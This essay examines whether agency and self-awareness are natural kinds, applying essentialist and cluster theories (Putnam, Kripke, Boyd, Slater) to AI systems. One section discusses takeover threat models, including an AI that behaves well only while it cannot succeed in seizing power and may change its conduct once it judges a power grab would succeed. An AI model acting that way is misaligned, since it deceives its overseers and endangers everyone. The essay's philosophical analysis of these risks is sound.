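# Natural kinds, cluster concepts and the metaphysical status of agency and self-awareness

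## What it means to ask whether agency and self-awareness are real kinds

A natural kind is a category that reflects a real grouping in the world and therefore supports explanation and prediction. The chemical elements are the usual examples. Philosophers of science have disputed since the nineteenth century which other categories are natural kinds and what makes them so. Agency (the capacity to act) and self-awareness (a system's capacity to represent itself as itself) are among the doubtful cases. People apply both terms to adult humans, some animals and, lately, AI systems. It is an open question whether each term refers to one thing in all these cases or to several things that happen to look alike.

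In *Natural Kinds* (2023), the philosopher of science Muhammad Ali Khalidi counts at least seven opposites of "natural" and argues that the relevant one is "arbitrary", or perhaps "conventional", rather than "man-made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) treats rutherfordium as a good candidate for a natural kind, even though it exists only because physicists synthesise it. So being built by engineers does not by itself exclude AI systems from any natural kind.

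### Gold, species and weeds

All gold has the same atomic structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that this structure identifies the element and accounts for its colour and malleability. Someone who knows that a lump of metal is gold can infer that it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature and withstand most acids. Gold is also sharply separated from other elements. Every atom has a whole number of protons, so nothing can lie between neighbours in the periodic table such as chlorine, which has seventeen, and argon, which has eighteen.

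A biological species is a looser kind. Sunflowers share a tall stem, broad rough leaves and a large flower head, usually yellow, and a gardener who has grown a few can predict what soil the next one will do well in. They resemble each other partly because of common ancestry and interbreeding. But there may be no essence of sunflower, meaning a property that all and only sunflowers have and that explains the other features they share. Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, grants that essences of species are hard to reconcile with evolutionary biology. She still counts species as natural kinds, and gives up the traditional assumption that a kind must have an essence.

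The Weed Science Society of America's *Do you have a weed, noxious weed, invasive weed or “superweed”?* defines a weed as a plant that causes economic or ecological damage, harms health, or is undesirable where it is growing. By the last criterion, the same plant can be a weed in a lawn but not in a meadow. "Noxious weed" is a legal status, which officials can give a species or remove without any change in the plant. Koslicki observes that, for all anyone knows, "chair" may turn out to be a more natural category than "weed", even though weeds grow by themselves and people make chairs. On this view, naturalness comes in degrees, with clear cases at both ends and much indeterminacy in between.

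### Projectibility

The practical difference between gold and weeds is how far one can reason from one case to the next. A category is projectible when people can reliably expect to find in some members what they have found in others. Koslicki's example is copper. Every sample observed so far has conducted electricity, so we infer that the next one will too. This inference works because each copper atom has a single outer electron that does not stay with its atom. These electrons form a cloud that spreads through the metal, and any other piece of copper has the same arrangement.

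Suppose a gardener sprays lambsquarters with a weedkiller made for broad-leaved plants, watches it die, and concludes that the next weed will die too. The next weed is crabgrass, which survives because it is a grass. Her reasoning had the same form as that of the person with the copper, but it failed because she generalized about weeds. A weed is an unwanted plant, and being unwanted has no bearing on how a plant's tissues respond to a chemical. Generalizing about broad-leaved plants would have given her fairly reliable predictions.

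John Stuart Mill argued that white things have nothing in common except whiteness and whatever follows from it. Of animals, plants, sulphur or phosphorus, by contrast, he wrote that "a hundred generations have not exhausted the common properties". The test is whether an investigator can learn more from something's membership in a class than the definition already states. Khalidi (2024), in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Natural Kinds*, gives the example of round and green things, which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. From the fact that something belongs to this class, one learns only that it is round and green.

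Projectibility is necessary but not sufficient for being a kind. Objects with a mass of one kilogram behave alike on a balance, but few would call them a kind. Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue" raises an older puzzle about where projectibility comes from. A thing is grue if it is examined before some date, say 2050, and found to be green, or if it is not examined by then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the form of the evidence doesn't favour "green", even though the two predicates give conflicting predictions for emeralds first examined after 2050.

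Goodman's own answer was based on how predicates have been used in the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he called a hypothesis projectible if it has support, no violations and cases still to examine, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden, typically by one whose predicates have a longer record of use in prediction. A realist about kinds also requires something in the world that binds the properties together. The two answers give the same result for copper but could differ for agency. "Agent" has a long record of use, but people built up that record on humans and other animals, so it does not guarantee that the word will support reliable predictions about a language model.

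### Working definitions

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to reach or keep a certain outcome across varied circumstances. A thermostat and its boiler hold a room at twenty degrees whether someone opens a window or the sun comes in. A stone rolling to the bottom of a hill ends up in a predictable place, but a wall in its way will stop it. By this definition, goal-directedness comes in degrees, since a system may withstand many disturbances or few.

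Agency, the capacity to act, is harder to define because accounts differ on what it requires beyond goal-directedness. Few people would say that the thermostat acts. The reason might be that it doesn't represent its goal, that it can't weigh one goal against another, or something else.

Self-awareness is a system's capacity to represent itself as itself, including its states, abilities or situation. The phrase "as itself" excludes cases like that of a patient who reads her own medical chart without noticing that it is hers. She has information about herself, but she will not act on it as she would if she read the name at the top. In writing about AI, the closely related term is situational awareness, which is an AI system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its use of that knowledge.

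Self-awareness in the sense used here is distinct from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Either could in principle occur without the other. A program might keep an accurate model of its own abilities and feel nothing, and an animal might feel pain without any conception of itself as the one in pain. Evidence that a system represents its own situation is therefore not, without further argument, evidence that it has experiences. Doubts about machine experience are also no reason to doubt that a machine can be self-aware in this sense.

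"Agency" and "self-awareness" started out as everyday words, and cognitive scientists have already questioned whether other such words name natural kinds. Khalidi reports that some researchers doubt that memory is a natural kind but think that memory for events and memory for facts may each be one; others have made a similar case about emotion and fear. "Agency" or "self-awareness" may likewise cover two or three kinds that usually occur together in humans, so the answer need not be a plain yes or no.

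Agency and self-awareness also look like functional categories, which group things by what they do rather than what they are made of. Predators are a standard example, since a jaguar, a stork and a rattlesnake have little anatomy in common. Philosophers disagree about whether such categories can be natural kinds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with pain, which humans, squids and snakes may all feel despite having very different nervous systems. Some conclude that "pain" names a disjointed collection of states. Others reply that psychology relies on functional categories to explain things, and that a kind can have members built in different ways. The dispute matters more for AI, since a language model has no nervous system at all. If agency depends on something specifically biological, findings about human agents give no reason to expect the same in a machine.

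### Why the question comes up about AI

When we call a system an agent, we usually expect certain behaviour from it. Human agents plan ahead, look for ways round obstacles and tend to object when someone tries to change their aims. Someone who learns that an AI system pursues goals, and therefore expects it to resist correction, is projecting from human agents to an artificial one. That inference is good if agency is a real kind like copper, but if agency is a category like weeds, each of those traits needs its own evidence.

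Some arguments about catastrophic risk depend more heavily on the categories. They rest on the assumption that there will be a first system that is truly an agent and knows its own situation, so that everything before it differs in kind from everything after. For instance, the forum post *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* expresses doubt that several layers of defence would help, because there will probably be only one situationally aware system on the first attempt that really matters. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes the related claim that some parts of a system's design will have to rest on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt in the real world.

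The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after. A passage from their online supplement, quoted by a commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, describes part of the difference in terms of self-awareness. The earlier AI does not see itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone, and the later AI does. They compare this to making a co-worker mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. He knows the townspeople can still beat him up and throw him out, so his good behaviour proves little.

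One participant in the same discussion replies that there will be no single match day, but a sequence of increasingly capable models already in use. On this view, any tendency to act covertly will change gradually from one model to the next and become visible well before the stakes become total. An opposing comment is that we still need to generalise from "before" to "after", even if the change between them is continuous. Both remarks could be true, because they concern different things that might change at a crossing point, which the phrase does not distinguish.

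### Three things that "crossing point" can mean

A crossing point is a stage in the development of AI systems at which one of them first has agency or self-awareness. Someone who predicts a crossing point may be claiming that the concept has a sharp boundary, that the systems' underlying properties change abruptly, or that the consequences change abruptly.

These are independent of one another. A doctor may define fever as a temperature of 38 degrees or more, which gives the concept a sharp boundary, but the patient's temperature rises smoothly through 38 and nothing special happens there. Nobody has fixed how much earth must move to count as a landslide, yet the slope gives way in seconds. If the earth falls into an empty valley, the consequences are slight. A river behind a dyke may rise steadily by a centimetre an hour until the water comes over the top and floods the town.

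The same cases can be constructed for AI. A legislature could define an agent as any program that can spend money without a person's approval, and the line would be exact even if the programs on either side of it were almost identical. A model could acquire the ability to represent its own situation over a short stretch of training without anyone noticing for months. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) examines the abrupt change in consequences. He ties the "first critical try" to the first moment, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Whether a system can do that depends partly on how well the rest of the world is defended, so the same model could be past that point in one world but not in another. Carlsmith accordingly suggests that people might prevent any single AI from ever reaching that position by keeping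 the rest of the world strong enough relative to it, though he thinks this is harder to achieve against many AI systems that can coordinate.

The question about kinds bears mainly on the abrupt change in properties. A definition can settle where a concept stops, and the consequences depend partly on factors like cyber defences and the balance of power. But whether a real feature of AI systems appears abruptly, or a group of features appears together, depends on the systems themselves. One traditional criterion for natural kinds connects the concept to the properties by requiring that there be no smooth transition from one kind to another. If there were one, people rather than nature would have drawn the border. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this criterion among the more contentious ones. Chlorine and argon meet it, but many philosophers reject it as a condition on kinds in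 general.

The kind question also bears indirectly on consequences. Suppose a model's abilities grow smoothly until it can correctly work out that an attempt to seize power would succeed. Its conduct might then change suddenly even though its abilities did not. The participant who expects gradual change cites a graph kept by the research organisation METR, on which the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has, on that participant's rough reading, quadrupled every year. That trend in ability does not settle how a system will use what it knows about itself. Safety tests on today's models support conclusions about later ones only if the models, like the copper and unlike the weeds, share whatever produces the behaviour.

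What makes a category a real kind determines what would have to change for a system to become an agent, and whether that change could happen all at once. Essentialists say a kind has an essence, as gold has its atomic structure. Cluster theorists say causes hold a kind's typical properties together, as in a species, though no single property is strictly necessary. Others say the category is a label whose boundary, like that of "weed", depends on the purposes of the people who use it.

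## Kinds defined by a shared essence

In the early 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the old idea that kinds have essences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many readers accepted their version because it made essences discoverable by science rather than elusive. Their argument starts from language. The usual theory at the time was that a speaker has a description in mind, such as "clear, odourless, drinkable liquid", and that "water" applies to whatever fits it. Kripke and Putnam replied that the description could be wrong about water and that something other than water could fit it.

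### The argument from samples

The argument in Putnam (1973), *Meaning and Reference*, has three premises. The first is that speakers use samples to fix what a kind word refers to. For example, someone defines "water" by pointing to a glass and saying that the liquid in it is water. He assumes it is the same liquid as most of what other people call water, and if the glass turns out to hold gin, he withdraws the definition.

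The second premise is that the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples, where being the same means agreeing in important physical properties. Speakers can use the word for centuries without knowing what these properties are. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam describes a lump of metal that passed every test for gold available to Archimedes but had a different inner structure. Archimedes would have mistakenly called it gold. Putnam adds that experiments could have made Archimedes doubt it himself. For instance, the lump might have separated into two metals when he melted it, while the rest of his gold did not.

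The third premise is that science discovers the shared nature. Water turned out to be H2O, and gold turned out to be the element whose atoms have 79 protons. If all three premises are true, nothing with a different structure could be water, even in circumstances very unlike ours. "Water is H2O" is then a necessary truth, although it took experiments to discover it.

Putnam supports the argument with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except for the liquid in its lakes and taps. The liquid, whose long chemical formula he shortens to XYZ, tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English-speaking inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth would assume that the word meant the same in both places until they analysed the liquid. Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, before anyone on either planet could have done the analysis. He imagines an Earth speaker and his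 exact double on Twin Earth, who have the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam argues that even then the Earth speaker's word referred to H2O and his double's to XYZ. Since nothing in their minds differs, the difference in reference must come from the liquids around them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts two other cases that Kripke used to separate a kind from its appearance. If explorers found animals that looked exactly like tigers but were reptiles, we would deny that they were tigers, so looking like a tiger is not enough to be one. If the yellow of gold turned out to be an optical illusion, we would conclude that gold had never been yellow, rather than that there was no gold, so the familiar appearance is not necessary either.

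These cases do not by themselves prove that kinds have essences. The philosopher Nathan Salmon objected that the argument also needs the premise that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. That premise is already a claim about essences, and it does not follow from a theory of how words refer. That leaves the intuition that XYZ is not water, which many philosophers share but someone could reject.

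In *Externalism without Essentialism*, Jacob McDowell rejects Putnam's grounds for essentialism. Putnam came to deny that essences are "built into the world" and made them depend on what speakers intend and want to explain. McDowell points out that chemists care about the structure of water because it explains how water behaves. If a liquid with a different structure behaved exactly like water, modern chemistry would be badly wrong somewhere, and chemists would have lost their reason for sorting liquids by structure. Kripke could still insist that such a liquid is not water, since on his view the essence of water doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But McDowell's objection shows that a hidden structure is worth calling an essence only if it explains something.

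Putnam also allowed that the samples might not share a structure. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel alike although jadeite contains sodium and aluminium and nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Similarly, tuberculosis has a single underlying cause, but some other diseases have turned out to be only sets of symptoms. In such cases, he said, superficial features determine what the word applies to. Learning a word from samples therefore does not show that it names a kind with an essence, and this applies to "agent" as well as "jade".

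### Atomic number

The chemical elements fit the essentialist picture best. An element's atomic number is the number of protons in the nucleus of each of its atoms. Every proton carries one unit of positive charge, so this number fixes the charge of the nucleus. That charge determines the number and arrangement of a neutral atom's electrons, and the outer electrons determine how the atom bonds. Hydrogen has one proton and therefore one electron, which it readily shares. This is why hydrogen atoms join in pairs to form a gas and so much hydrogen occurs in water and organic compounds.

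Nineteenth-century chemists could tell the elements apart by their melting points, reactions and other observable behaviour, without knowing about nuclei. Essentialists nevertheless give atomic number priority because it explains that behaviour, not the other way round.

Atomic number changes only in whole steps. When a neutron in a neptunium-239 nucleus emits an electron and becomes a proton, the nucleus goes from 93 protons to 94 and becomes plutonium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to separate the claim that the kind neptunium has an essence from the claim that each neptunium nucleus must remain neptunium for as long as it exists. The same nucleus plausibly survives the change, in which case the second claim is false even if the first is true. An essentialist about agency could likewise say that a system became an agent during training and was the same system throughout.

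Even here the essence leaves much unexplained. Diamond and graphite have different properties, though both are carbon. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 have the same number of protons but differ in how radioactive they are, so a physicist interested in decay will classify atoms differently from a chemist interested in bonding. A list of ingredients isn't enough to identify a compound. Cyanic acid and fulminic acid each contain one atom of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, joined in a different order, so the essence of a compound must include the arrangement of its atoms. This helps an essentialist about minds, since the same arrangement might occur in more than one material.

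### Ellis's stronger version

Kripke and Putnam's arguments concern particular kinds and allow for kinds without a hidden structure. The Australian philosopher Brian Ellis claims that every natural kind has an intrinsic essence, one that its members have independently of their relations to anything else. He also holds that the essences of the most basic kinds explain the laws of nature. For example, electrons repel one another because of their charge, and a particle without that charge would not be an electron. It follows that the laws could not have been different, which most people find hard to believe. Ellis accepts this consequence because it explains why things must behave as the laws describe.

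Ellis adds that if two kinds overlap, one must be a subdivision of the other. He also adds the contentious condition that there can be no smooth transition between kinds. He counts processes and properties as kinds as well as objects and substances, so he would not exclude agency just because it isn't a stuff like gold. But he limits natural kinds to physics and perhaps chemistry, which excludes agency and self-awareness along with everything else in psychology.

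Even without that limit, the demand for an intrinsic essence would be a problem for situational awareness. Suppose that two identical copies of a model both represent themselves as being in a safety test, but only one of them is. Only that copy knows its situation. As with Putnam's two speakers, the difference comes from their surroundings rather than from anything inside them. An essentialist could reply that the kind is the inner capacity to form such representations, and that this capacity produces knowledge when conditions are right.

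### Species

Biological species were once the standard examples of natural kinds, but they do not have intrinsic essences. Biologists have found no sequence of genes that all and only members of the fruit fly species *Drosophila melanogaster* have. If they did find one, a mutation could remove it from some of the flies' descendants without producing a new species. Internal similarity is not sufficient for membership in a species either. An animal that evolved on a distant planet and resembled a cat in every detail would not be a cat, because it would not share the ancestry of cats.

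Ellis responds by denying that species are natural kinds. This keeps the theory consistent, but the theory then doesn't explain why a species supports so many reliable predictions. Others count species as natural kinds with a historical essence, such as descent from a certain ancestor. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte defends such a view, which fits Kripke's claim that a person could not have had different parents.

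A historical essence picks out all and only the members of a kind, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, it explains much less than atomic number does. Siberian huskies and border collies share an ancestor, yet huskies have a double coat that suits them to cold, while border collies cope well with heat. Common descent makes likeness probable but doesn't guarantee it. If agency had a historical essence, such as descent from a line of evolved animals, no language model could ever be an agent, however it behaved. That would settle the question about AI but wouldn't help anyone predict what a model will do. Many philosophers have concluded that species are better understood as clusters of properties.

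### Minds in different materials

Pain in humans, squids and snakes has already raised the second difficulty. David Lewis took it further by imagining a Martian who writhes and groans when injured but whose nervous system has nothing in common with ours. If the Martian is in pain, any essence pain has cannot be a microstructure.

Jaegwon Kim compared mental kinds to jade. Each sample of jade is either jadeite or nephrite, and its properties are explained by those of the mineral it consists of. Pain in humans would similarly have one explanation and pain in Martians another. This threatens projectibility, because a chemist who has tested only nephrite cannot assume that jadeite will react the same way. If human and artificial agents are related like the two minerals, findings about human agents do not carry over to artificial ones.

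Functionalists such as Jerry Fodor reply that a mental kind is defined by its role, meaning what causes a state, how it affects other states and what behaviour results. The essentialist can then propose a functional essence, which would have to specify a system's parts and the causal relations between them, but not what the parts are made of. All members of the kind, and only they, would need to have this organisation, and it would have to explain their other typical properties. For agency, the essence might consist of a state that represents an outcome, a process that predicts the results of the available actions, and a step that selects the action whose predicted result is closest to that outcome. This would explain why an agent tries another route when the first one is blocked, whether it has neurons or chips.

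The worry is that functional sameness often explains too little. Knives are tools for cutting, and people have made them from stone, glass and steel. Someone who learns that an object is a knife can infer that it cuts, but only because knives are defined that way. They can't infer whether it will rust or shatter, because that depends on the material. Similarly, a functional essence that specifies only what a system does restates the behaviour people used to identify it, without explaining that behaviour.

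One way to meet the worry is to require a computational essence, which specifies the steps the system takes to get from input to output. For example, one program might multiply two-digit numbers by looking up the answers in a stored table, and another by doing long multiplication. They give the same answer to every two-digit problem, but the table has no entries for three-digit numbers, while long multiplication still works. We can therefore predict how each program will handle new cases from its procedure, but not from its earlier answers.

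An essence that specifies the steps of a procedure more exactly explains more about the systems that share it, but fewer systems will share it. A language model, for example, might perform the same role as a human planner by a different procedure. Some philosophers answer that there are few ways to carry out a demanding function, so systems that perform it will also resemble each other internally. Eyes offer some support for this view, since squid and vertebrates evolved them separately and both ended up with a lens that focuses light on a retina. Only comparing the mechanisms behind planning could establish whether planning constrains them as tightly as optics constrains eyes.

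### Steps and degrees

Like Ellis, essentialists usually say that kinds must be sharply distinct. They reason that an essence belongs to all members of a kind and to nothing else, so there can be no unclear cases. But this follows only if a thing must either have the essence or lack it. An essence has to be common to the members, unique to them and explanatory, and a property that comes in degrees can be explanatory.

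Temperature is an example. In a simple gas such as helium, the average energy of the molecules' movement is 3/2 *kT*, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is a constant. Heating the gas from 300 to 301 kelvins raises this energy by a third of one per cent. The formula has no point at which the gas becomes hot. Yet the energy explains why a heated gas presses harder on the walls of its container, just as the number of protons explains how an atom bonds.

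Ellis could object that temperature is a quantity and that "hot things" are not a natural kind, since people decide what counts as hot. This reply is fair on his terms, but it relies on his extra condition that nature must draw the boundary. Someone who drops that condition can say that things belong to the kind by degrees, or that people set a threshold on a real scale. Putnam allowed membership to come in degrees. He remarks that "tree" has borderline cases, that the line between these and the clear cases is itself fuzzy, and that a strict account of what the word applies to would need sets that things can partly belong to.

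The two sorts of essence can also occur together. A molecule either is or isn't H2O, but a mixture of water and alcohol can contain any proportion of H2O. A graded quantity can produce an abrupt change in something else. As water cools, its molecules lose energy gradually, but at 0°C they begin to form ice crystals.

A functional essence might be of either sort. In a hand-written program, the routine that compares predicted results with a goal is either present or absent. Training a neural network adjusts its many weights by small amounts, so a similar process could influence a few of the network's choices at first and most of them later. It could also appear suddenly, as ice does. Even if someone discovered that all agents share this process, they would still need to study how it develops in training to know whether it appears gradually or suddenly.

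## Kinds as clusters of properties held together by causes

The philosopher Richard Boyd gave the best-known account of kinds that lack an essence, which he called homeostatic property clusters. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, Chloé de Canson (2026) illustrates the idea with horses, which typically have four legs and three gaits, eat plants and lead complicated social lives. A horse that loses a leg or has a fourth gait is still a horse. None of these properties is strictly necessary, but they occur together far too often for it to be chance. Horses have these properties because their ancestors passed them on.

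### Boyd's definition

Cluster definitions were already familiar when Boyd wrote. On the older accounts, a thing belongs to a category if it has enough of the properties on a list, and the meaning of the category's name determines the list. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) kept the list but argued that in many scientifically important kinds, the unity of the properties is "mainly causal rather than conceptual".

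A homeostatic property cluster is a family of properties that often occur together because some of them favour the presence of the others, because underlying mechanisms keep them together, or both. The clustering must also matter for explanation and prediction. A member of the kind can lack some of the properties, and researchers have to find out which properties and mechanisms count towards membership, and how much. In physiology, "homeostasis" is how a body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady.

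Under Boyd's definition, the properties in a cluster can support each other, or an underlying mechanism can produce them. In a child, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary, so the two skills can support each other without a third thing that produces both. A virus, on the other hand, may cause a fever and a rash that have no effect on each other. De Canson points out that most later writers ignore mutual support and treat Boyd's theory as if it always required an underlying mechanism. According to *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico 2021), Boyd even accepted in 1999 that the properties of some of these kinds can stay together without any homeostatic mechanism. Objections to mechanisms therefore count more against the usual version of the theory than against Boyd's own.

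Boyd's 1999 paper describes the theory of natural kinds as a theory of how classification helps people find projectible hypotheses. A category does this when it fits the causes at work in the world, so the more people use a category to explain and predict, the less convention should matter in its definition. Boyd expects little convention in the definition of "gene" and expects the definition of "fish fork" to be largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York State falls in between. The law requires consent, which is a psychological state with causes and effects, but its rules about which clergy may perform the ceremony are mostly conventional.

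### How a species holds together

Boyd's main example is a biological species. Its members share features of anatomy, physiology and behaviour, though imperfectly, and they stay alike largely because they interbreed. Suppose a mutation for a thicker coat arises in one herd of wild horses. If the herds exchange mates, the mutation can spread to the others over many generations. A herd cut off on an island will not receive it, and in time its horses may come to look and behave differently from those on the mainland.

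Boyd's 1999 paper, quoted in Slater's *Natural Kindness* (2014), adds several other mechanisms. Members of a species face similar pressures from natural selection. Some of their genes work well only in combination, and the way an embryo develops limits which variations are possible. Animals also change their surroundings, as beavers do when they build dams, and these changes may favour the same traits in the next generation.

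These causes explain why a vet who has treated a hundred horses can expect the next one to react to a drug much as the others did. Because none of the causes works perfectly, she will sometimes be wrong.

The island herd shows how undecided cases arise. At first the island horses plainly belong to the old species. After a very long separation they may be unable to breed with mainland horses, and biologists will then call them a new species. In between, some pairings produce fertile foals and others don't, and only some of the typical traits have changed. Boyd holds that biological theory and the needs of research may then leave open whether an animal belongs to the species. This differs from the case of Archimedes, who did not know what his false gold was, because even a complete description of the island horses might leave their species undecided.

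Boyd thinks that biologists would make the classification worse if they removed the uncertainty by stipulating that a new species begins when fewer than half of the pairings are fertile. New species come from populations intermediate between the old species and the new one, so a definition that ruled out intermediates would obscure how evolution works. He concludes that a kind need not have necessary and sufficient conditions, and that the demand for them comes from an outdated ideal of precise language.

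A cluster can have blurred edges even if undecided cases are rare or short-lived. Some new plant species, for example, have arisen within a few generations, when an accident doubled the plants' chromosomes and left them unable to breed successfully with their parents' species.

### Family resemblance

Ludwig Wittgenstein had already argued that some ordinary words, such as "game", apply to things with no common feature. Chess has a winner, but throwing a ball against a wall does not. Many card games need several players, but patience needs only one. Wittgenstein compared the overlapping similarities between games to those between members of a family, who may share a build, an eye colour or a way of walking in various combinations. The comparison is slightly misleading, because relatives resemble each other through shared ancestry, and no such common cause has to explain why people call all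 these activities games.

Ian Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomed Boyd's homeostatic clusters as the best recent contribution to the theory of natural kinds, and thought they helped to defend Mill's account of real kinds. But he complained that Boyd treated "property cluster" and "family resemblance" as meaning much the same. Wittgenstein had introduced family resemblance to contrast words like "game" with words like species names, which are Boyd's favourite examples.

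Hacking had also conjectured that how many family-resemblance words group things depends on social factors. Boyd took this as a challenge to cluster kinds in general, and replied that in many of them the grouping depends on causes. The two positions are compatible. Hacking adds that he and the earlier writers he followed never cared whether kinds had necessary and sufficient conditions, so he had no reason to reject a kind for lacking them.

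A checklist of features cannot show whether a category is a family-resemblance concept or a homeostatic cluster. Someone might define an agent as anything with at least four of six features, such as planning, learning from mistakes and persisting after setbacks. That definition could fit either sort of category. To show that it describes a cluster in Boyd's sense, one would have to find that the features occur together more often than the definition guarantees, and that something causes them to. If nothing does, having four of the features does not make a system more likely to have either of the other two.

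### Diseases as a test case

De Canson has recently defended the narrower form of Boyd's approach, which requires a mechanism. She argues that if diseases are natural kinds, they are homeostatic clusters, but she does not argue that they are natural kinds.

Her main example is multiple sclerosis. Immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells that do further damage. The damaged nerves then transmit signals badly. This one process explains several things that doctors observe. Damage to the optic nerve causes loss of vision, and damage elsewhere can affect the bladder or the heart. The lesions are visible on scans of the brain and spinal cord. Many patients improve on drugs that suppress the immune system, and disability tends to increase as more myelin is lost. Patients vary a good deal, as one would expect of a cluster, and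 researchers still do not understand how the disease produces fatigue, the worst symptom for many people.

The category "fever of unknown origin," by contrast, groups patients who have a fever that doctors cannot explain and who may have nothing else in common. If a drug helps one of them, doctors have little reason to expect it to help the next.

De Canson identifies a disease by the process that keeps producing its features, such as the uncontrolled division of lung cells in lung cancer. The original cause is not enough to define the disease, because smoking can lead to lung cancer in one person and coronary heart disease in another.

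Some conditions seem to have no mechanism. Low iron, for example, is a state of the body that often causes no symptoms. De Canson answers that low iron by itself is not a disease. When it reduces haemoglobin production so much that the blood carries too little oxygen, the patient becomes tired and short of breath. That condition is iron deficiency anaemia, which does have a mechanism. She also excludes broken bones, because doctors distinguish injuries from diseases. This exclusion agrees with medical usage, but it protects the theory partly by narrowing the theory's scope. A broken leg also supports predictions about pain, X-rays and healing, and those predictions need an explanation too.

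### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

In 2009, the philosopher Carl Craver raised the most discussed objection to Boyd's theory, which is that nature does not determine how many mechanisms there are. The number matters because, if mechanisms define kinds, scientists should divide a category that turns out to have two mechanisms and merge categories that turn out to share one. They might split schizophrenia into two disorders, for example, or treat major and minor depression as one. Craver accepts that scientists revise categories in this way.

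Craver takes a mechanism to consist of parts and activities organised so that together they do something the parts could not do alone. To describe one, a scientist must decide which of the many influences on the outcome to include. For example, she must decide whether multiple sclerosis begins when the T cells attack the myelin or with whatever caused them to attack. She must also decide how much detail to give, since two patients' mechanisms may be the same in outline but differ at the molecular level. Craver thinks the right choice depends on what she wants to explain.

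Onishi and Serpico describe a further difficulty that arises when causes and clusters do not match one to one. People can get HIV through sex or through shared syringes and develop the same illness. In late syphilis, by contrast, the same infection can damage the heart in one patient and the nervous system in another. Someone who wants to prevent a disease may classify cases by how people catch it, while someone who wants to treat it may classify them by what is going wrong in the body.

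Craver also sees a possible regress. On Boyd's theory, two people's liver cells belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains their properties. If those kinds of mechanism are also homeostatic clusters, they need further kinds of mechanism to hold them together. The series might end in chemical kinds with essences, but Slater doubts that it always would, because biological mechanisms vary about as much as the things they maintain.

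De Canson accepts part of the objection but denies that it does much harm. In one form of multiple sclerosis, the body repairs some of the myelin, so patients have periods of partial recovery. In another, it never does, and their symptoms persist. Doctors treat these as one disease or two depending on whether the difference matters for the case, and De Canson sees no need for a single correct answer. But no purpose would justify grouping multiple sclerosis and heart disease as one disease, because no mechanism underlies just those two. People can choose only among groupings that have a causal basis, and most of the groupings one could invent have none.

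Some interests also seem compatible with realism. Khalidi reports a realist reply that if scientists' interest is in describing accurately what there is, they have to find the real groupings to serve it. The opponent would have to show that some other interest determines the boundaries between kinds.

These replies make a convincing case that kinds are real, but accepting them means giving up the idea that there is only one correct way to count kinds. If planning in people and planning in machines share a mechanism in outline but differ in detail, there may be no answer to whether they are one kind until someone specifies what the category is for. A psychologist studying whether both get stuck on the same sorts of problem may be right to group them together, while an engineer who wants to repair them may be right to treat them separately.

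### Stability without mechanisms

Slater proposes dropping the mechanisms altogether. He argues that a mechanism is not sufficient for a useful kind, because mechanisms can fail. For example, he needs a steady temperature in his guest room, but the thermostat maintains it only while it has power. If the wiring is unreliable, his guests will be uncomfortable even though the room has a homeostatic mechanism. He imagines building a robot to switch the thermostat back on, but then something would have to keep the robot working.

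Slater also argues that mechanisms are not necessary. Biologists at first thought the fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* were physically identical. They are separate species, so interbreeding cannot keep them similar. He suggests that the likeness may last because nothing has disturbed it since the two lines separated, rather than because some process corrects disturbances. Natural selection may even be making the members of a species less alike, by favouring the largest and smallest over those of middling size. The species could still support reliable predictions in medicine or conservation, where changes over thousands of generations matter little. Outside biology, an up quark always has the same charge and spin, perhaps because of a basic law of physics rather than any mechanism.

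A defender of Boyd could answer that inheritance is a mechanism, since it copies traits from parents to offspring. Slater replies that inheritance is imperfect enough to let species evolve. Counting it as the stabilising mechanism only when traits stay the same would make the claim empty.

Slater's own condition is that the properties form a clique, like five friends who usually go about together. Anyone who sees three of them at a shopping centre can bet that the other two are nearby. A cluster is cliquishly stable if, for many smaller groups of its properties, anything that has the group probably has the whole cluster, and if this would still be true in a range of other circumstances. Having the whole cluster here means having a good many of its properties, not necessarily all of them.

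The connection between the properties has to be stable, but an individual need not keep them for long. Fever, cough and aching muscles might be a clique in influenza, even though a patient loses them all within a week or two. How probable the connection must be, and which other circumstances matter, depends on the science that uses the category. This brings back some of the dependence on interests that Craver found in mechanisms, but Slater accepts this.

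Onishi and Serpico argue that his account has a more serious drawback than it appears to. In 2013 two biologists reported that a young planthopper, an insect, has tiny gears on its hind legs that make them move together when it jumps. Anyone who found such gears in a single insect would expect to find them in others of its kind, because a structure that complicated must have a genetic or developmental cause, which the others probably share. A stable cluster of known properties gives no reason to expect that the others will share a property nobody has seen before. Yet Mill's mark of a real kind was that investigators can go on learning new things about its members.

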